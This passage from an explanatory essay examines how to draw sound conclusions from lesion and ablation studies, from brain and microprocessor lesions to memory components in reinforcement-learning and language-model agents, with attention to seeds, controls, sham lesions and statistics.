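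### Misleading lesions in connected systems

Brain regions influence one another, so a lesion can change behaviour by upsetting the balance between them. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, simulated damage to the network that links the cortex with the thalamus. They tracked how the loss of activity spread, then applied each of the usual kinds of inference to the results. Every kind, including double dissociation, readily led them to attribute functions to the wrong structures.

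Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues (2016) describe a real case, the Sprague effect, in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*. Damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain impairs vision, but further damage to the superior colliculus on the other side can partly restore it. The superior colliculi are a pair of structures that help an animal turn towards what it sees.

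A simplified model shows how this could happen. Suppose each colliculus makes the animal turn towards the opposite side if its total input is above zero. Each colliculus receives +1 from the eyes, +1 from the cortex on its own side and −1 from the other colliculus, for a total of 1. Removing the right cortex reduces the right colliculus's total to 0, so the animal no longer turns left but still turns right. Removing the left cortex instead stops the animal from turning right but not left.

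This is a perfect double dissociation, but it doesn't show that the right cortex contains the ability to turn left. If the experimenter removes both the right cortex and the left colliculus, the right colliculus returns to 1 and the animal turns left again, though it can no longer turn right. The right cortex was needed only to offset the inhibition from the left colliculus.

Zavaglia and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, researchers can infer each region's true contribution only by testing every combination of intact and damaged regions. Young and colleagues are more optimistic about what lesions can show if researchers also know how the parts are connected, though they consider this knowledge necessary but not sufficient. Their method used lesion effects to recover reliable information about which structures contributed to which functions in a simple network that reproduced normal,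 impaired and restored turning.

People who study artificial agents have an advantage here because they know exactly how the modules are connected. In the Memory Recall Agent, for instance, each memory row contains a copy of the LSTM's state. Damaging the LSTM would therefore also corrupt what the agent stores, so a fall in the mapping score would not show that the LSTM itself remembers the directions.

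### The Donkey Kong transistor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested standard neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand completely. It used a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles. Other researchers had reconstructed the chip's circuits from microscope images, including its 3,510 transistors, the switches that carry out its computations.

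The processor's "behaviours" were three Atari games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording lesioned one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. They forced the transistor's input high, so that it stayed permanently on, although they describe this as removing it.

According to their counts, 1,560 of the lesions stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, 186 stopped only one and 1,565 stopped none. (The counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) About 5% of the transistors seemed necessary for just one game. A researcher could call one of them a Donkey Kong transistor and another a Space Invaders transistor, and the pair would form a double dissociation.

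But no transistor is specialised for Donkey Kong. Transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use. If only one of the three games subtracts two numbers before it draws its first frame, a transistor used only for subtraction will appear specific to that game, but a fourth game that also subtracts would need it too. As Jonas and Kording point out, the finding is only indirect evidence of what a transistor does and is unlikely to generalise to other games.

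The kind of lesion may also have affected the counts. A transistor that is always on sends a false signal through the circuit, much like the spoofing that Li and Janson describe in neural networks. Forcing each transistor off instead might have produced a different list of game-specific transistors.

Much of the problem comes from the choice of behaviours. Each game combines a huge number of operations, and any of them could explain why a lesion affects one game and not another. Jonas and Kording write that the lesions could have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. Lesioning larger parts, such as the whole graphics chip, might also roughly separate functions, but they do not think that locating a function explains how it works.

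The two tasks in the Memory Recall Agent's double dissociation are better matched than Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, since both use the same screen and actions. But they differ in how many things the agent must remember, for how long, and whether it must recall a direction or compare two patterns. Any of these differences might explain why removing the memory harms performance on one task more than the other. An experimenter could test them by varying one at a time, for example by keeping the delay fixed and increasing the number of pictures from one to 50. If the deficit grew steadily with the number of pictures, that number would be the likely reason.

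### Dissociations as tests of a prediction

Dissociations can still be useful evidence. Chater, a cognitive scientist, argues that double dissociation is not a reliable general method for uncovering the structure of the mind, but that researchers should judge each case on its merits, along with other evidence. Even a single dissociation can be informative. Some people with brain damage can still read real words but struggle with made-up ones, which is hard to explain with certain network models of reading.

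A pattern of scores that modularity predicts does not prove modularity if many systems without modules also produce it. Henson, in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, makes this point about a different kind of evidence, in which the effects of two factors add together. Modularity can imply additive effects, but finding them may still give a researcher no evidence about whether there is more than one module.

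A dissociation is therefore much stronger evidence when a researcher predicts it in advance. If a particular dissociation has an 80% chance of appearing under the hypothesis and a 5% chance under the alternatives, observing it multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by 16 (0.80/0.05).

Now suppose the researcher instead looks through all 78 pairs of 13 tasks for any dissociation. If each pair had an independent 5% chance of showing one under the alternatives, the chance of finding at least one would be

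1 − 0.95⁷⁸ ≈ 0.98

Finding one would then hardly change the odds. The 98% is a rough figure because pairs that share a task are not independent, but a search like this still provides much weaker support than a prediction.

By this standard, the memory result is the stronger half of the Memory Recall Agent's dissociation. Fortunato and colleagues expected the external memory to be most useful on the mapping task, because an agent can solve it by storing single images and looking for exact matches. The MERLIN study had also found that agents needed an external memory for this task. It would have been harder to predict that the memory would make no difference to Change Detection, where the delay can last more than a minute.

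### From a deficit to a mechanism

A part is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient, given the rest of the system, if adding it produces the behaviour. Lesions test only necessity, and only under the conditions of the experiment. Single lesions can also miss parts that can substitute for each other. *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* discusses this as "degeneracy".

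The Memory Recall Agent's scores can also be used to test whether each component is sufficient for its task. The agent with neither memory nor CPC scored 33.4 on the mapping task. Adding memory raised this to 50.0, while adding CPC lowered it to 30.8. On Change Detection, adding CPC raised the score from 26.4 to 48.4, while adding memory left it at 26.2. So each component was enough to solve its own task when added to an LSTM agent. This is better evidence than the lesions alone because it shows that memory and CPC do not depend on each other for these tasks.

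Reversing a lesion in an animal can show that the deficit did not come from permanent damage elsewhere. In a network with frozen weights, the agent is bound to recover, because undoing the lesion restores the original network. The experimenter learns more by restoring only some of what the lesion removed. In the coloured-square task, for example, the experimenter could wipe the whole external memory and then put back only the 75 rows from the first room. If the agent picks the right square again, those rows are sufficient for that choice, given the rest of the agent.

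A stricter test is to replace the part with something the experimenter understands. Jonas and Kording suggest that we understand part of a system when we can describe its inputs, outputs and operation accurately enough to substitute an artificial version. On the mapping task, an experimenter could replace the learned memory search with a short program that returns the row written when the current picture first appeared. If the agent still scored 50, the task would require the search only to find that row. If the score fell, the agent must also have been using the memory in some other way.

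An agent's errors can also help to choose between mechanisms. The agent without CPC apparently failed at Change Detection even when delays were short, so its failure can't be explained just by its LSTM forgetting the pattern during long delays. Half of the training episodes had delays of 2 to 8 seconds, and the other half had delays of 64 or 128. An agent that did well at short delays and guessed at long ones would have averaged about 38 points, but the agent without CPC scored 26.2. It may never have learned to store the pattern at all, or to compare it with the next one.

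The most convincing explanations of a deficit predict which errors the damaged system will make. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, sometimes read a word as another with a related meaning, such as "tree" for "forest". Plaut and Shallice explained this with a network that settles into stable states, called attractors, which correspond to words or meanings. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* recounts their argument that damage distorts the attractors, so the network can settle into a related state instead of the right one. They cut connections, removed units and added noise to the weights, and all three kinds of damage led to equivalent deficits, so the deficits are unlikely to be a quirk of one lesion method.

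An experimenter could test the Memory Recall Agent in the same way by adding noise to its memory searches during the mapping task. If the memory finds pictures by similarity, the agent should often confuse a picture with the one most like it, and look in the direction paired with the lookalike. If the two pictures have different directions, a random wrong answer among the four possible directions would match the lookalike's direction only a third of the time. If 80 out of 100 wrong answers matched it, the experimenter would have good evidence that the memory searches by similarity, as well as evidence that the agent needs the memory.

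## What else could cause the deficit?

Removing the Memory Recall Agent's external memory lowered its average score by 15.3 points. The loss of that memory accounts for the whole drop only if nothing else put either the intact agent or the one without external memory at a disadvantage. Chance, unsuitable settings and the timing of the measurement can each create a difference between two agents' scores or hide a real one.

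### How many seeds are enough?

Fortunato and colleagues trained each version of the agent with three seeds. If the errors of the two averages are independent, the deficit has a standard error of √(3.9² + 4.6²) ≈ 6.0 points.

If an experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% confidence intervals would contain the true value. With many seeds, the interval would extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the deficit, from 3.5 to 27.1 points. With only three seeds per agent, the standard errors are rough estimates, so the multiplier rises to about 2.8 and the interval runs from −1.4 to 32.0 points. This interval is probably too wide, because each average combines 13 tasks, but the averages alone don't rule out chance as an explanation for the deficit.

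The results on individual tasks are more convincing. The full agent outscored the agent without memory on all 13, although the margin on What Then Where was only 0.01 points. If chance alone decided the other 12 tasks, the same agent would score higher on all of them about once in 2,000 experiments. The memory therefore almost certainly helped, but the size of the benefit isn't known to within ten points.

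Three seeds is not unusual. According to Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, researchers commonly use three to ten runs, largely because of the computing time required: five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of processor time. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, consider five runs almost always too few for strong claims, and say even 30 can be too few.

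The main problem is that scores often don't cluster around an average. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two common algorithms 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. Only about 32% of the resulting score distributions were compatible with a bell curve. On one pendulum swing-up task, 30% of the runs with the PPO algorithm failed.

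Suppose that a successful run scores 100, a failed run scores 0, and 30% of runs fail. If the same agent were run in two groups of three, the groups' average scores would differ by at least 33 points about 65% of the time, and by at least 67 points about 17% of the time. An experimenter who removed a useless part could therefore find a large deficit by chance.

Rare failures can also hide a real deficit. Patterson and colleagues describe a task on which about 5% of runs with another algorithm, DQN, did very badly. A set of ten runs would include none of these failures 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), and a set of three would include none 86% of the time. If a component's only benefit is to prevent such failures, removing it will probably show no deficit in a small experiment.

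The choice of summary statistic can also hide failures. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It gives narrower confidence intervals than the median and excludes outliers. But if removing a component makes 20% of runs fail and leaves the others unchanged, the interquartile mean on that task hardly changes. Patterson and colleagues make a similar objection, and think the measure is most useful across collections of tasks, where a few trivial or impossible ones would otherwise dominate the average.

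Agarwal and colleagues calculate intervals with the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing runs and measures how much the summary varies. These intervals were about as reliable as they should be with ten runs per task, pooled over 26 games, but too narrow with three runs.

An experimenter can estimate in advance how many seeds a lesion study needs. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explain how the number of seeds determines the risk of missing a real difference. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, a common approximation for an 80% chance of detecting a true deficit *D* is

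*n* ≈ 16σ²/*D*² seeds per agent

The published errors for the Memory Recall Agent imply a standard deviation of about 7.4 points. Detecting a 15-point deficit would take about four seeds per agent, or slightly more because the standard deviation is uncertain. Detecting a 5-point deficit would take about 35 seeds per agent. Ranking several similar algorithms is harder still. *Position* (2024), which criticises the field's reliance on benchmarks, presents evidence that reliably identifying the best algorithm can require hundreds to thousands of seeds for each algorithm and environment.

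### Settings that suit only the full agent

Settings that don't suit the lesioned agent can also cause a deficit, and running more seeds won't fix this. A learning rate that works well with an external memory may be too high without one, in which case the experimenter will find a deficit that a lower learning rate would have removed.

Fortunato and colleagues used the same settings for every version of the agent, chosen so that as many versions as possible would perform adequately. This is much fairer than tuning the full agent and copying its settings to the others. But they did little tuning outside the four psychology tasks, and none for the reconstruction loss.

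On the What Then Where task, the LSTM agent with memory earned 26.2 of the 50 available points, and adding reconstruction reduced this to 3.0. An agent that looked in one of the four directions at random would earn about 12.5, so the reconstruction agent did considerably worse than guessing. Missing information can't explain a score that low, so something probably went wrong in training, perhaps because the reconstruction loss had too much weight. Fortunato and colleagues tried two weights for the contrastive loss on this task but only one for reconstruction, so the result is poor evidence about what reconstruction can do.

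Tuning each agent separately could remedy this, but it biases the comparison if the experimenter tries more settings for one agent than the other. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and each score is measured with a standard error of 5 points. The best of the 20 will look about 9 points better than it is. If the lesioned agent gets only one setting, a useless component will seem to be worth about 9 points. The full agent is more likely to benefit from this bias because it has settings that the lesioned agent lacks, such as the size of the memory keys.

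Patterson and colleagues describe a two-stage procedure that removes this inflation. The experimenter first tries various settings with a few seeds each, then measures the best one again with new seeds. The first stage can still pick a setting that isn't the best, so the second can understate what an agent can do. In a lesion study, both agents should get the same number of settings and seeds in the first stage.

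### Matched size and sham lesions

Removing a memory also makes the network smaller, sometimes by a surprising amount. On the visuomotor mapping task, the Memory Recall Agent's LSTM had 512 units. It received 256 numbers describing the image and another 512 from the memory. An LSTM with *H* units and *I* inputs has about 4*H*(*H* + *I*) weights, so

with memory: 4 × 512 × (512 + 768) ≈ 2.6 million

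without memory: 4 × 512 × (512 + 256) ≈ 1.6 million

The lesion removes about 40% of the LSTM's weights, plus about 0.2 million weights used to search the memory. Widening the LSTM to about 720 units would restore the original total. If the wider agent still failed, the loss of weights would be unlikely to explain the deficit.

This control isn't perfect, because a wider LSTM can also store more and may be harder to train. A sham lesion avoids both problems. In animal research, a sham operation repeats every step of the surgery except the removal of tissue, so researchers can measure the harm done by the surgery itself. For the agent, an experimenter could keep the whole memory but have each search return a row from an unrelated episode, from the first step of training. The agent would have the same weights, inputs and computation as the full agent, and would lack only useful memories. If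 it matched the agent with no memory, the lost information would explain the deficit. If it did worse, the irrelevant rows probably distracted it.

The simplest sham lesion is to retrain the full agent unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this by comparing two sets of runs of the same algorithm. Even with 100 runs in each set, the median scores could differ by 20%. In a similar experiment, a deficit of that size would need other evidence before it could be attributed to the lesion.

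### Scores with no room to move

A lesion can't lower a score that is already at chance. In one version of Spot the Difference, the agent has to notice which of two blocks has changed its pattern of movement. The full Memory Recall Agent scored 0.47, about what it would get by guessing, and the agent without memory scored 0.46. The task may still depend heavily on memory, but this comparison can't show that because the full agent never learned the task.

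A ceiling effect can also hide a deficit. This may have happened on the visuomotor mapping task, where the agent got a perfect score with or without the contrastive loss.

Experimenters sometimes create a floor by accident. Mountain Car is a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. Early agents often took thousands of steps in their first episode, but a later version of the software stopped every episode after 200. Patterson and colleagues found that one algorithm looked much better and more consistent with the short limit, because an agent that would have been stuck for thousands of steps was penalised for only 200. The same limit would make a lesion that caused an agent to get stuck look less harmful than it was.

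Lesion studies work best on tasks that the full agent does well, and far better than guessing, but not perfectly. If an experimenter can adjust the difficulty, for example by lengthening the delay, it is worth testing both the full and the lesioned agent at several levels.

### When to measure

A lesioned agent may learn more slowly but eventually do just as well. Suppose the full agent reaches 90% after one billion steps and the lesioned agent needs three billion. An experimenter who stops at one billion might report a deficit of 60 points, while one who waits until four billion would report none. The first measurement reflects how fast the agent learns, and the second reflects what it can eventually learn. This distinction also matters for MERLIN, where removing retroactive updating mainly slowed learning.

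On a task about the order of a chain of objects, the Memory Recall Agent improved earlier with reconstruction than with the contrastive loss, but the final scores were close (10.9 and 10.3). Stopping training early would have made the choice of loss look much more important.

Averaging scores over the whole of training mixes learning speed with final performance, and can reverse a ranking. Tanaka and Mahmood compared PPO with another algorithm, SAC, on 48 tasks. PPO averaged 28.1% of the maximum score over the whole of training and SAC averaged 26.8%, but over the last 100,000 steps SAC led by 32.5% to 29.9%. PPO also had ten times as many steps to learn in. It is safer to report separately the number of steps each agent needs to reach a given score and the score at which its learning curve flattens out.

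Some researchers instead report the best point in training. Fortunato and colleagues smoothed each run's scores, averaged them over a sliding window, and took the highest window. This favours agents whose scores vary more. Suppose two agents both have a true score of 80 throughout, measured in 100 independent windows. If the measurements vary by 5 points for the first agent and by 2 for the second, their best windows will average about 92.5 and 85, so the first will seem 7.5 points better. Neighbouring windows in a real run have similar scores, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

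This bias can be larger than the effects researchers are looking for. Two algorithms, CURL and SUNRISE, appeared to improve on an older one, DER, but their scores came from procedures that took a maximum. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's procedure, it did far better than CURL. They attribute most of the apparent gains of both newer algorithms to these scoring procedures.

The choice of window probably contributed little to the Memory Recall Agent's deficit, although this has been only partially checked. Fortunato and colleagues also tested each agent, as it was at the moment of its best training score, on unfamiliar versions of the tasks. A lucky streak in training would not carry over to these tests. Removing the memory lowered the average by 13.5 points at intermediate sizes and by 14.9 at the largest, close to the 15.3 points in training.

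### Matched episodes in a robot-memory study

When an experimenter alters an agent without retraining it, the original and altered versions can attempt the same episodes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* with SimpleARM, a memory for simulated robots controlled by already trained networks. The memory stores records such as which container covers a cube, how many repetitions the robot has completed, and the route it saw in a demonstration. One network proposes the next subgoal, and the system follows a fixed rule, consulting the memory only if the subgoal has a gap that a record can fill.

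In one lesion, Zhang and colleagues replaced this rule with a vision-language model, which decided at every subgoal whether to use the memory. They ran both versions on the same 50 episodes of each of 16 tasks. Success fell from 67.38% to 55.50%, so the robot did worse when a model made the decision than when the rule did. The 800 pairs of episodes divide up like this:

| | Model decides: success | Model decides: failure |
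|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule: success | 416 | 123 |
| Fixed rule: failure | 28 | 233 |

Only the 151 episodes with different outcomes can show which version is better. If the lesion had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The sign test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 28 to 123:

*p* = 2 × Σₖ C(151, *k*) / 2¹⁵¹ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, summed over *k* from 0 to 28

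where C(151, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* episodes out of 151.

Matching also makes the size of the deficit more certain. For two versions A and B whose outcomes have a correlation of ρ,

variance of the difference = σ²(A) + σ²(B) − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)

Some episodes are hard for both versions, so their results are correlated, with ρ about 0.63. Matching the episodes therefore lowers the standard error of the 11.9-point deficit to 1.5 points, compared with 2.4 for two unrelated sets of 800 episodes. Without matching, Zhang and colleagues would have needed about 2.7 times as many episodes for the same precision.

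Giving two agents the same seed and training them from scratch is much less effective. Agarwal and colleagues trained an algorithm twice with the same 100 seeds and found very little correlation between the two sets of scores. Graphics processors don't perform calculations in exactly the same order each time, and the tiny differences this causes can grow during training.

The tiny *p*-value depends on the 151 episodes being independent, but episodes of one task share the same objects and the same weaknesses in the robot's software. Fifty failures with the same cause are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to 50. Three tasks account for 74 of the net loss of 95 successes. If each task counts once, 11 got worse, two got better and three stayed the same, which gives a *p*-value of about 0.02. The standard error of the average deficit across tasks is 4.8 points rather than 1.5. The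 1.5-point error is appropriate for a claim about these 16 tasks, but a claim about other tasks like them needs the 4.8-point error.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the loss between two groups of tasks. Before adding up the results, they had identified ten tasks on which the system keeps records the model could retrieve. Success fell by 17.2 points on these and by 3.0 points on the other six. A general disruption, such as a slower or clumsier robot, should have affected both groups, so the difference strongly suggests that the problem lay in how the model used the memory.

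The logs support this explanation. On a task that requires the robot to count swings, the fixed rule never looked up an object's record, but the model did so 29 times per episode. The record then replaced the position the robot could currently see, which disrupted the count. Success on this task fell by 38 points because the lesion added irrelevant memories, not because it removed useful ones.

Timing may explain part of the 54- and 56-point drops in success on two other tasks, in which the robot presses a button and then has to find a hidden cube. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues made the system refine its instructions more often, which delayed the button press. Success on the same two tasks fell by 20 and 22 points, even though the contents of the memory had not changed. A good sham lesion would ask the model for its decision at every subgoal but follow the fixed rule regardless.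 If success still fell, the extra step itself would be the cause.

Some comparisons in the study serve as shams. Two versions that should behave identically gave different outcomes in about one episode in eight, but their overall success differed by only 0.42 points. A change to how the system selects its source of evidence made 44 episodes better and 44 worse. Many individual outcomes would therefore have changed without any lesion, so only the imbalance between gains and losses is evidence of an effect.

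### The largest of many lesions

Zhang and colleagues tested ten alterations on 16 tasks, which gives 160 differences. One of the larger ones is a 16-point loss on a cube-finding task with moving containers after they removed the memory for routes. But the system never stores a route on that task, so there was nothing to remove, and they attribute the loss to variation between runs. A researcher who saw only this result might have tried to explain why finding a cube depends on remembering routes.

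The more lesions an experimenter tries, the larger the biggest accidental deficit is likely to be. If ten components are all useless and each deficit has an error of 6 points, as in the Memory Recall Agent, the largest of the ten will average about 9 points. The experimenter can keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% by dividing the usual 5% threshold by the number of lesions, so that each of the ten has to reach 0.5%. The largest deficit is still likely to be an overestimate, and to correct it the experimenter has to repeat that lesion with new seeds and report the second result.

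## Do the same inferences hold for language-model agents with memory modules?

A language-model agent chooses what to do by continuing a text, called the prompt, which describes its task, recent events and the available actions. Its memory is often a database of notes or old conversations. When the agent needs them, the software finds the most relevant entries and copies them into the prompt. This text is stored outside the model's weights, so an experimenter can remove the memory without retraining the model.

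Most of the reasoning about other neural agents also applies to language-model agents, including the distinction between removal before training and damage after training. A model trained with a memory may have learned things that remain after the memory is removed. An off-the-shelf model was not trained with the memory, but the agent still has to build its memory before using it, and a component can matter for building the memory without mattering for its use. The main new difficulty is that the lesion also changes the prompt.

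### Removing a memory changes the prompt

Suppose a prompt contains 1,000 words about the task and 1,500 words of retrieved notes. Deleting the notes removes information, but it also makes the prompt 60% shorter. The shorter prompt could improve the agent's choices, because language models often overlook relevant evidence in long inputs. The drop in performance would then understate how much the information helped.

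The instructions in the prompt are another problem. For example, *MemHarness* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose prompt includes advice to search a memory bank when in doubt. If an experimenter empties the bank but keeps this advice, the agent may waste steps searching it. If the experimenter also deletes the advice, the prompt will differ from those the agent was trained with.

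MemHarness has a feature that would make a good sham lesion. When the agent judges that none of the retrieved notes apply, the software inserts an instruction to rely on observation and reasoning. An experimenter could insert the same instruction in place of the notes after every search, so that the agent would lose only the notes and keep its familiar instructions.

Another solution is to keep the memory and vary its contents. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory for Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in Minecraft. Its system, MFM, stores images, actions and results in files, along with a searchable index and the agent's own notes. One agent explored a world, and new agents then received its memory from the first 3,000 steps, the first 6,000 steps or the whole journey, or no memory at all. Each new agent had to find and mine a particular ore in the same world.

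The new agents succeeded in one of 12 attempts with no memory and in 11 of 12 with the full memory. Those whose memory ended before the explorer had found the ore did no better than those with no memory. The agents therefore needed a record of where the ore was, because having a memory and instructions for using it didn't help on its own.

### What training with a memory leaves behind

MemHarness most clearly separates a memory's effects during training from its effects during use. Wu and colleagues trained a fairly small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and on a simulated online shop (WebShop). During training, the agent writes short pieces of advice based on its successes and failures, and stores each with a description of the situation it came from. Before the agent acts, a search returns the three most relevant pieces, and the model rewrites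 them for its current situation or rejects them.

Wu and colleagues call this rewriting "reconstruction", but it has little in common with the reconstruction losses of MERLIN and the RMA. Those losses train a decoder to rebuild the agent's observations. The rewriting has no such decoder and improves through reinforcement learning, mainly from success at the task. Unlike a reconstruction loss, it also runs while the agent acts, so disabling it in a trained agent can change the agent's behaviour.

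In one case, the agent had cooled a cup and needed to put it on a side table, but the search returned advice about putting a credit card on a coffee table. The agent rewrote the advice to refer to the cup and the side table. These are the success rates with and without the main components:

| Agent | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85.2 | 75.6 |
| Memory disabled at test | 83.0 | 73.6 |
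| Memory kept at test, rewriting disabled | 79.6 | 74.6 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 76.4 | 66.1 |

On ALFWorld, the full system scores 8.8 points higher than reinforcement learning alone. Disabling the trained agent's memory lowers the score by only 2.2 points, so three-quarters of the gain remains. On WebShop, 7.5 points of the 9.5-point gain remain. If the memory caused the gain, it evidently did so mostly during training.

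There is some doubt about whether the same inferences hold. Before reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues trained the model on 400 examples per benchmark, which they prepared with GPT-5.1, to teach it how to search the memory and summarise its experience. Their list of settings shared by all the trained agents does not include this step, so the other agents may not have had it. The model solved only 7.6% of ALFWorld tasks afterwards, so the step taught little skill directly, but it could still have made later learning easier. A good control would be an agent with the same preparation and training, but with a memory that always stays empty.

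The test deficit is also uncertain. The published scores for each type of task are consistent with a test of 140 episodes, which would give each average a standard error of about 3 points, so a deficit of 2.2 points could easily be due to chance. The agent with its memory disabled also has the same scores on all six types of task in the ordinary test and in a test with unfamiliar rooms, so at least one of the comparisons probably uses results from the wrong episodes. The full system scored 85.9% in the unfamiliar rooms, which makes the deficit there 2.9 points, also a small difference.

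Disabling only the rewriting did more harm on ALFWorld than disabling the whole memory. This may be because advice about the wrong objects is worse than no advice, much as irrelevant records disrupted counting in the robot-memory study. However, the difference is only 3.4 points, and on WebShop disabling the whole memory did more harm.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether the rewriting responds to the agent's situation. They had a language model change one fact in each of 1,000 ALFWorld situations so that the retrieved advice no longer applied. The agent then rejected the advice 6.4% of the time, up from 0.6%, but still passed the advice on unchanged in 37.3% of cases. On WebShop, the agent rejected 72.1% of the advice even when it applied, so removing its memories there wouldn't hurt its performance much.

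### A memory that only training uses

In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a model with a memory that the finished agent never uses. The model attempts a task, receives feedback, writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. If the second attempt goes well, the software stores the reflection to help with later ones. The model also learns to produce its successful second attempts without any reflection, because at test it sees only the task.

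This memory, like an auxiliary loss, affects the trained agent only through its weights, so Shi and colleagues removed it before training. They used two models and three tasks: crossing a frozen lake, answering questions with a search tool (HotpotQA), and Sokoban. The scores are average rewards, with a maximum of 1.

| Model and task | Full method | Without memory | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
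| Qwen3-4B, frozen lake | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-4B, HotpotQA | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Olmo3-7B, frozen lake | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Olmo3-7B, HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Olmo3-7B, Sokoban | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Removing the memory lowered the score by only 0.015 on average, and Olmo3-7B scored 0.04 higher at Sokoban without it. Shi and colleagues suggest that a weak model writes some inaccurate reflections early on and keeps reusing them from memory. This could happen because a reflection enters the memory whenever the next attempt succeeds, even by luck. But Shi and colleagues give no error estimates for these scores, and Olmo's gain may just be chance. Filling Olmo's memory with reflections from a better model would test the explanation. If inaccurate reflections are the problem, Olmo should then do better with the memory than without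 it.

After the lesion of reflection, the model still made a second attempt, and its prompt contained the full record of the first attempt with a general instruction to improve, so the deficit can't be due to losing the extra attempt or the feedback. But this lesion also disables the memory, because an agent that writes no reflections has none to store. The fairest measure of reflection alone is the difference between the last two columns, which averages 0.15, about ten times the effect of the memory.

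### Building a memory and answering from it

Even when a model's weights never change, an experimenter can separate a component's effect on building the memory from its effect on using it. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *RecMem*, with a system that answers questions about long conversations. The system has three stores. The first holds every exchange word for word. Once enough similar exchanges accumulate, a language model summarises them as an episode in the second store. The model then compares the summary with the original exchanges and writes any missing details as separate facts in the third.

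The full system answered 81.1% of questions correctly on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations. Accuracy fell to 51.9% without the word-for-word store, 70.6% without the facts, and 79.9% without the episodes. The large drop without the word-for-word store is expected because anything that hasn't come up often enough to be summarised exists only there. Removing the episodes did little harm because the facts partly make up for their loss.

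But the episodes also help build the store of facts. Dai and colleagues tested a version that extracted facts directly from the conversations, without episodes to compare them with, and also answered without episodes. It scored 74.2%. Removing the episodes only when answering lowers the score by 1.2 points, while removing them from both stages lowers it by 6.9. Testing only the finished memory would therefore miss more than four-fifths of the episodes' contribution.

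Some of this difference may come from the prompt, because Dai and colleagues had to delete the instructions for comparing facts with episodes. They left the rest of the extraction prompt unchanged, which limits the problem but can't remove it. The other lesions also changed the length of the prompt. By default, the system retrieves ten exchanges, five episodes and ten facts for each question, and when they removed one store, they kept the limits for the others the same. An agent without facts therefore had 15 items instead of 25. Letting it retrieve ten more exchanges would show whether it needed the facts themselves or just more evidence.

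### When a lesioned agent does worse than a simpler one

Su and colleagues tested MFM's components with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on two long Minecraft tasks. The agent completed all ten milestones on the way to mining a diamond and 16 of the 24 on the way to killing the Ender Dragon. Without persistent memory, it averaged 6.3 milestones on each task.

On the dragon task, the agent reached 9.7 milestones without its stored images, 9.3 when a plain chronological log replaced the index, and 9.0 without consolidation, the step that turns experience into general notes and plans. These three deficits add up to 20 milestones, about twice the 9.7 that the whole memory contributes. On the diamond task, the same three deficits and the one from removing the agent's written procedures add up to 4.0, close to the whole memory's contribution of 3.7.

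The components may depend on one another more in the harder task, but measuring progress by milestones in Minecraft could also produce this result. Many milestones depend on earlier ones, so any lesion that makes the agent miss one also keeps it from reaching later ones that depend on it. Three lesions could then stop the agent at about the same point for different reasons. The full agent reached exactly 16 milestones in all three runs, which suggests that it too was stuck at a particular step.

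Comparing MFM with simpler systems gives reason for caution about the size of these deficits. VISTA, which keeps images but has no searchable index, reached 12.7 milestones with the same model, while MFM without its index reached 9.3, even though it still had its images and procedures. The lesioned agent may have done worse because the rest of MFM was designed around the index. For example, its notes cite past episodes, and these citations are less useful if the agent can't easily look up the episodes. The deficit from removing the index shows how much MFM relies on it, but overstates how much worse an agent designed without one would do.

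### A second lesion that undoes the first

*BMAM* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system with modules named after parts of the brain. The "hippocampus" stores dated episodes, the "temporal lobe" stores facts, and the "amygdala" marks some memories as important. The "prefrontal cortex" controls where the system looks for an answer and holds up to ten recent items, and the "basal ganglia" store habits and procedures. The researchers removed the modules one at a time and in some pairs, and tested each version on the same 199 questions from LoCoMo.

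| Modules removed | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 77.4 |
| Hippocampus | 52.8 |
| Amygdala | 75.4 |
| Basal ganglia | 76.9 |
| Temporal lobe | 81.4 |
| Prefrontal cortex | 82.4 |
| Hippocampus and amygdala | 73.4 |
| Hippocampus and temporal lobe | 74.4 |
| Prefrontal cortex and temporal lobe | 78.9 |
| Prefrontal cortex and amygdala | 77.9 |

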